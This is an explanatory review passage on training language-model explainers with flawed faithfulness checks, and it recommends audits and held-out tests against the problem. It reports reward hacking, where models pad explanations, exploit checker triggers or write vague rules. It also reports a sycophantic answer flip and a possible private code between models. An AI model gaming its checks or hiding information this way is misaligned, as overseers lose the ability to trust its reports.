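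*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on the gap between the measured and true average rewards. If the reward is at most 1, and the outcomes according to the check differ from the true outcomes by a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ (using natural logarithms), the gap is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. At round 5, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.016, which limits the gap to 18 points. By round 30, the actual gap is far larger. The theorem still holds, but $\varepsilon$ has grown because training has moved the explainer towards the explanations that the check gets wrong. The guarantee therefore needs a value of $\varepsilon$ that holds for the trained explainer, which nobody can measure before training.

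Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a gap of this kind in a related loop, where a small model learned from a stronger model's corrections of its rejected maths answers. According to the check, about 3% of the answers users received in each round were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. The training had damaged the small model instead of teaching it to exploit the check. This damage was not visible inside the loop because every figure available there came from the check. These results come from a single training run.

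### Random errors and consistent ones

Without the 1% that always pass, the same loop would eventually produce an explainer that is always faithful. A check can wrongly pass a fifth of unfaithful explanations and still be a good training signal, if its errors are random and it passes faithful explanations more often. The danger is any kind of unfaithful explanation that passes more reliably than faithful ones, even if it is rare at first.

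Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated this difference with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. They added errors to a perfect answer checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though its accuracy levelled off below normal. Accuracy fell almost to zero with "python", because the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

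The rate of false passes at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and complete collapse was possible even when that rate was very low. The outcomes depended on how easily the model could learn the trigger and whether the accompanying behaviour interfered with correct work. An explainer that learns to overstate its edits may do little harm if it still names the right cause, but one that learns to replace the real cause with a safe one is useless.

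Wrongly rejecting good explanations is much less harmful than accepting bad ones. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared the two kinds of error by fine-tuning a model on its own passing programs, keeping the training set the same size. Removing three quarters of the correct programs changed later performance by only 0.03 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Adding false passes, which are incorrect programs that the check accepts, at a 25% rate lowered performance by 1.58 points. Many correct programs are interchangeable, so losing some has little effect, but each false pass teaches the model something wrong. If explanations behave the same way, a check used for training should be stricter than one that only decides what a clinician sees.

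### The theorem on curated data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved that repeatedly training generative models on outputs people select optimises the models for those people's preferences. Their motivating case was image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user four pictures. Users pick their favourites, which end up in public datasets, and developers train new models on those datasets.

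In their model, a user picks an output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ represents the user's taste. If the user chooses among very many outputs, each round of training multiplies the probability of $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so $e^{r(x)}$ corresponds to $a(e)$. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for departing from the original model. The penalty therefore weakens with each round without anyone choosing to weaken it.

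They prove that the model converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest possible reward. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns the selected data exactly. It also assumes that the reward is the same in every round and has a maximum, and that the original model already produces outputs at that maximum with positive probability. The worked example meets all these conditions, because 1% of its explanations always pass, so in the limit the explainer writes only explanations of that kind.

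They also trained an image generator for ten rounds on pictures that a classifier had helped to select. In each round, they kept 2,500 of the generator's 50,000 pictures, favouring those the classifier labelled with high confidence. The selection rule did not mention any category, but the mix became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. An explanation check could have the same side effect, favouring the causes that are easiest to confirm.

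If the check is whether people find an explanation acceptable, the reward may change, because readers get used to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to preferences that change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and loss of diversity as the main risks.

### What slows the drift

Real training differs from the ideal in several ways, most of which help. The simplest is stopping early. In the example, stopping at round 5 would give an excellent explainer, but knowing when to stop requires a test of faithfulness other than the check. Real loops can also be long, and Zelikman and colleagues ran 36 rounds on school maths problems before adding hints. They retrained the original model in each round, which limits overfitting but does not undo the earlier filtering, because the training data still come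 from the latest model.

The process is also slower when users choose among only a few outputs or a round draws only a few explanations. When a user picks one of four outputs, a single round can raise the probability of any output at most fourfold. If a round draws only 50 explanations, there is a 61% chance that none belongs to the always-passing 1%, and then training can't reinforce that kind directly. A round with 1,000 explanations will almost certainly include some.

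Fresh data can stop the drift altogether, depending on what the data contain. Suppose a share $h$ of each round's training set consists of explanations that auditors have confirmed as faithful, and the rest are survivors. The share of always-passing explanations is then multiplied by $(1-h)/A$ each round, where $A$ is the pass rate. Once the ordinary errors have gone, $A$ is at least 90%. If $h$ is above 10%, the factor is therefore below 1 and the always-passing explanations die out. Below that threshold, the faithful share settles at ten times $h$, so with 5% audited data, half of the explanations end up faithful.

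Unaudited data help less. If half of each training set came unfiltered from the original explainer, the always-passing share would settle at about 10%, but the original explainer's ordinary errors would keep returning, and only 35% of explanations would be faithful. When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of the training data real photographs in the image experiment, the categories stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. But with four options per choice, their guarantee that the model stays close to the original data applies only if less than a quarter of the training data comes from selected outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when someone was deliberately corrupting the selection.

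An explainer with too little capacity to learn what to write for each patient separately won't reach the ideal distribution, which slows the drift. But what it learns from one patient also affects what it writes about others, which can make its explanations false. In the earlier example where every explanation was true, the subject model relied on blood pressure alone for half of its patients, but four fifths of the passing explanations named it. If an explainer trained on those explanations learned only this overall proportion, it would name blood pressure alone for 80 of every 100 patients. That is true of only 50, so at least 30 of its explanations would be false, even though it was trained only on true ones.

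## Experiments that trained models on explanation checks

Researchers who train an explainer on a flawed check can rarely measure how much the flaw distorts its explanations, because they usually have only another imperfect check to compare against. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by training a language model to explain decisions whose true reasons a computer can list, so they could compare each explanation's training score with its true score.

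### Decisions with known reasons

The decisions come from access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. A request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination of the data and any earlier violations. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a program can compute the decision for each. The policy takes the place of the subject model. The explainer in the main experiment is Qwen3-4B, a small language model that reads the request, the policy and the decision, then writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

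A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that settles the decision whatever values the other features take, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were removed. One decision can have several. An explanation's precision *P*, which here counts features and not explanations, is the share of its cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Its recall *R* is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that it cites, using whichever reason gives the highest share. The true score is

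$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Late in one training run, the explainer cited eight features for a blocked request when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, for a score of 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven flawed checks. The *sufficiency check* measures how fully the cited features determine the decision. It gave the eight-feature explanation a full score because a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when irrelevant ones are added. The *recall-only check* measures recall but not precision, and the *outcome-only check* tests only whether the explanation states the right decision. A fourth check randomly misreads which features the explanation cites. Of the remaining three, one treats related features as identical, another uses an outdated policy with one rule missing, and the third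 uses a language model (Claude Haiku) to identify the cited features.

### Selection error as an audit before training

A team can measure a check's selection error without training a model. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations for 60 requests. Some were faithful, some cited half of a sufficient reason, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant ones. The researchers paired these explanations and calculated how often each check ranked the worse one higher.

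The outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. A faithful explanation and an irrelevant one usually tie because both state the right decision, and a tie counts as half an error. The sufficiency check had a selection error of 0.208. If a decision depends on exactly three features, an explanation that cites two of them scores 0.80, and one that cites all ten features scores 0.46. The sufficiency check still ranks the second higher, because two of the three features may not determine the decision and all ten always do.

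Selection error can be low even when a check is often wrong. When one particular rule is missing, the outdated policy gets 10.1% of all decisions wrong, but its selection error is only 0.042 because it rarely reverses the order of two explanations.

The audit also records whether a check scores explanations too high on average, which makes it *optimistic*, or too low, which makes it *pessimistic*.

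### What each check taught the explainer

The explainer had already learned to write such explanations from examples, and scored 0.731 on 96 decisions from policies not used in training. Each of the 150 training steps generated eight explanations of one decision and made those with above-average rewards more likely. The selection errors below come from a second audit, which used the kind of policies in the training set. The table gives both results for any check the researchers ran twice.

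| Check used in training | Selection error | Average over- or underrating | Steps with no signal, of 150 | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
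| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

Training on the exact score raised the true score to a mean of 0.871. Training on the sufficiency check lowered the true score to 0.667 in the first run, while the check's score was 0.940. The explainer had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, citing an average of 6.0 near the start of that run and 7.5 near the end. In the second run, the average rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The researchers had predicted this padding before training. Training on the recall-only check led to the same behaviour, with a check score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

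The outcome-only check soon stopped providing a training signal. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually received the same reward and none was above average. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score. This check had the highest selection error of any check but did less harm than the sufficiency check, which provided a training signal for longer.

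To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied selection error *s* by the share *u* of steps in which the rewards differed. *Damage* is how far the final score falls below the 0.871 that exact training achieved:

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

The best-fitting β was 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only check, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16. The researchers fitted the formula to 13 finished runs, so its accuracy on those runs doesn't show that it can predict new ones.

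The check that misread 15% of features did about as much harm as the sufficiency check, but a team would notice its failure much more easily, because it underrated the explanations and its scores fell during training. The sufficiency check gave near-perfect scores while the explanations got worse.

Three checks did little or no harm because this kind of training depends on how explanations rank within a group, so an error that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect. One of the three, a language-model judge, gave an average of 0.884 early in training to explanations whose true score was 0.731. The researchers informally expected the explainer to exploit the judge, but the audit had found few reversed rankings. In a single run with one judge, the final score was 0.865, almost the same as with exact training.

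### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, adding a second explainer, Phi-3.5-mini, and varying the training setup. Sufficiency training did worse than exact training in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The explainer always cited more features after sufficiency training than after exact training. The outdated policy and the merged features again did little harm.

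The amount of damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. In one case the formula predicted 0.31 and the result was 0.08. In a typical new run, exact training scored lower than before (about 0.80 instead of 0.87) and sufficiency training scored higher (about 0.71 instead of 0.65), which narrowed the gap between them. The researchers tested several possible causes, including the number of trainable weights, numerical precision and the amount of training, but none explained the difference. Optimistic checks again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same *s* × *u*, by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval is wide, from 1.0 to 10.5.

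Two replication results suggest caution about checks that appear harmless. One outcome-only run lost 0.094, as much as the sufficiency run with the same settings, although its scores on the check stayed near perfect. Sufficiency training barely harmed Phi-3.5-mini at first (a loss of 0.02), but the loss rose to 0.09 when the model had received more initial training. An explainer may need some skill before it can exploit a check, so a test on a weak explainer could miss the problem.

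The largest explainer in these experiments had four billion parameters. It was also given the policy, so the results are about a model explaining written rules rather than its own decisions.

### Filtering and rewriting a model's own reasoning

No oracle can list the true reasons for a language model's decisions, but several groups have trained models on checks of their explanations and then tested the results in other ways. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) checked chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They ran the model on each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning written with the hint and predicted the model's answer without it. The reasoning passed if the prediction matched the model's actual answer.

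This method relies mainly on filtering. When the reasoning failed the check, the model rewrote it to admit the hint's influence, up to ten times, until a version passed. Training then made passing reasoning more likely and failing reasoning less likely, with extra weight on cases where the reasoning had helped or misled the simulator. In a typical first round, about 80% of the reasoning passed immediately and 90% of the rest passed after rewriting, so coverage was 98%.

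Before training, the simulator detected the hint's influence in 12% of the cases where the hint changed the answer on SNLI, the sentence-pair task. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that was given only the model's answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model first argued that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it was not.

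Hase and Potts used a score equal to the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared. For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. It reached 81% on hints absent from training, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning on the same check without rewriting. A smaller model trained on one dataset improved by 28 to 47 points on three others.

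The improvement was limited. When the hint argued against an answer instead of for one, the score for Qwen3-235B rose only from 53% to 57%. Separate training on more general changes to the question, such as asking about the least instead of the most, raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on hints did not help with these general changes, nor did training on the general changes help with hints.

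### Rewarding explanations directly

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that matched behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. In a separate context, it responded to a request of that type. The same model then judged, from several ethical viewpoints, whether the response followed the rule, and the average verdict was the reward.

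The test used a different model and task. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule were true. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that it should accept under the rule. On 400 other requests near the boundary, the normalised simulatability gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. The negative score before training means that the original rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse than having no explanation.

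A second experiment used an exact check. The model learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and was then rewarded for stating a probability of heads that matched its flips. On ten coins left out of the reward training, agreement between the stated bias and the bias in the model's flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on examples of the correct biases for the other 90 coins did about as well on these ten, at 0.62.

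Without safeguards, the rules in the first experiment became vague statements such as "be safe", which fit almost any response. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to specify what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. The jurors' opposing viewpoints also helped, because jurors tend to disagree about a vague rule. Vague rules returned with Qwen3-8B, which complied with so many training requests that a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

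Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, also used a direct reward. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the insertion changed the model's decision. The explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the decision, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would average 0.5.

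For hints, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means it correctly chooses whether to mention an insertion 83% of the time. The correlation was as high as 0.691 on datasets outside the training set. Training on one kind of insertion transferred much less well to other kinds. Llama trained only on random words reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints, and the other combinations showed no comparable effect.

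These figures may overstate the improvement in explanations. Cheah and colleagues recorded each insertion's influence once, using the original model, but training can change the model's decisions. They acknowledge that decisions may have drifted towards those records. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original model's. Explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations carry less risk of a false mention but give the reader less information.

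### Learning from constructed explanations

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained a model to name the input word whose removal most reduced its confidence in its answer. They found this word by erasing each word in turn, and used neither a filter nor a reward. In two other formats, the model learned to blank out the word or replace it with one that would change the answer. They tested whether the edit changed the answer in a separate session, as Madsen and colleagues did.

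The share of explanations that passed rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model size, task and format. For the 13-billion-parameter model on short messages labelled by sentiment, the share rose from 14% to 26% when the model named a word and from 30% to 60% when it replaced one. Removing a single word often isn't enough to change an answer, and even the constructed explanations in the naming format passed only 30% of the time.

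The test resembles the procedure that produced the training examples, so transfer between formats is better evidence of a general improvement. Models trained only to name a word also did better at blanking out and replacing words. Training on naming also improved results on other tasks, by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics, but training on the other two formats did not transfer reliably. The scores exclude explanations that broke the format rules, so the results before and after training can cover different inputs.

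### Gains on one faithfulness metric and losses on another

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one faithfulness metric improves others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one metric. They then trained some models to imitate the highest-scoring chain (best-of-*k* filtering) and others to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The study covered three models of four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

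Four of the metrics alter the written reasoning by cutting it short, replacing it with filler, inserting a mistake or rewording its opening. The answer should change in the first three cases and stay the same in the last. When a model was trained on one of these metrics, its score on another rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the changes had been random, about 36 would have risen in each set. Transfer was especially inconsistent between the mistake and rewording metrics, possibly because a model that becomes more sensitive to any change in its reasoning will do better on the first and worse on the second.

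Another metric removes the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model's weights, rather than altering the text, and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this metric transferred more reliably, improving scores on the text-based metrics in 47 of 55 comparisons. When models were trained on a text-based metric instead, the effect on their knowledge-removal scores depended heavily on which one was used. On the science questions, training with the filler test achieved about 83% of the gain from training on the knowledge-removal metric, while the mistake test achieved only about a fifth. All these gains were small, at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

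Shanklin and colleagues proved that two faithfulness measures can rank the same explanations in opposite order, and a similar disagreement between measures occurs in training. A developer who reports a gain only on the metric used in training has therefore not shown that explanations became more faithful in general.

### Text that reconstructs an activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use a check that learns along with the explainer. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the subject model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text. Part of a second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the numbers. Reinforcement learning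 rewards the explainer directly for a small reconstruction error. If *h* is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies first learned from ordinary summaries of the text, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

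The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the explainer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers checked the later runs for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

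Tests that were not part of the reward gave encouraging results. On five tasks where the researchers knew what information the activation should contain, the explanations became more informative, although on one task accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. The explanations also helped diagnose a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it switched languages. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

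However, the explanations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant while the score rose. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a specific source that the text never mentions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. False claims related to the text's subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated false ones, so the reward can favour a wrong detail on the right theme. Claims about broad themes were more accurate, as were claims that recurred in explanations of neighbouring words.

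*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* found that a variant of the explainer that only quotes its input reconstructed activations nearly as well as the original. A quotation can identify the passage the subject model is reading without describing how the model processes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated that their explainer might copy its input, and they saw some quoting. They limited explanations to under 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and trained on longer texts, which prevented complete copying, but the quote-only result suggests that partial copying may be enough for a high score. The Russian case is better evidence because the faulty training examples confirmed the explanation independently of the reconstructor.

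### Designs that kept the check informative

Pres and colleagues' work shows most clearly why a final test should use a check kept out of training. In another version of their experiment, they left the stated rules alone and trained the model's responses to match them. The Llama jury rated the responses as more consistent with the rules, and the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the simulatability gain measured with Gemini was −0.29, lower than before training. The rules would have seemed to be better explanations if the jury's scores had been the only test.

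A separate test can still miss the flaw if it reports only a combined score. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their explainers on five real access policies. The one trained on the sufficiency check had the highest average *F*₁, at 0.779. The two scores after exact training were 0.740 and 0.745, and the differences were within the margin of error. The sufficiency-trained explainer cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, but about 30% of the features it cited were irrelevant. This padding is easier to see when precision and recall are reported separately. In the original runs, the number of cited features set the sufficiency-trained explainers apart within the first third of training, while the length of their explanations looked normal.

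Before training, a team can use Arunkumar and colleagues' audit to find out which bad explanations a check ranks above good ones. For a hospital's counterfactual check, the test set might include explanations that set every value to its healthiest level but attribute the result to blood pressure alone. If the check ranks those above accurate explanations with smaller edits, the team should fix the check before training, for example by penalising unnecessary changes. The test set covers only the tricks that someone thought to include, so it doesn't replace a test after training.

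For that later test, the hospital could measure how well each explanation predicts the subject model's answers on similar records, as long as the explainer never received those results as feedback. If the team also uses the test to choose between explainers, the winner's score will tend to be too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. For example, if ten training runs all produce explainers that are faithful 60% of the time, and auditors examine 200 explanations from each, the highest-scoring explainer will score about 65% on average. The team would need a new sample to find out that it is no better than the other nine.
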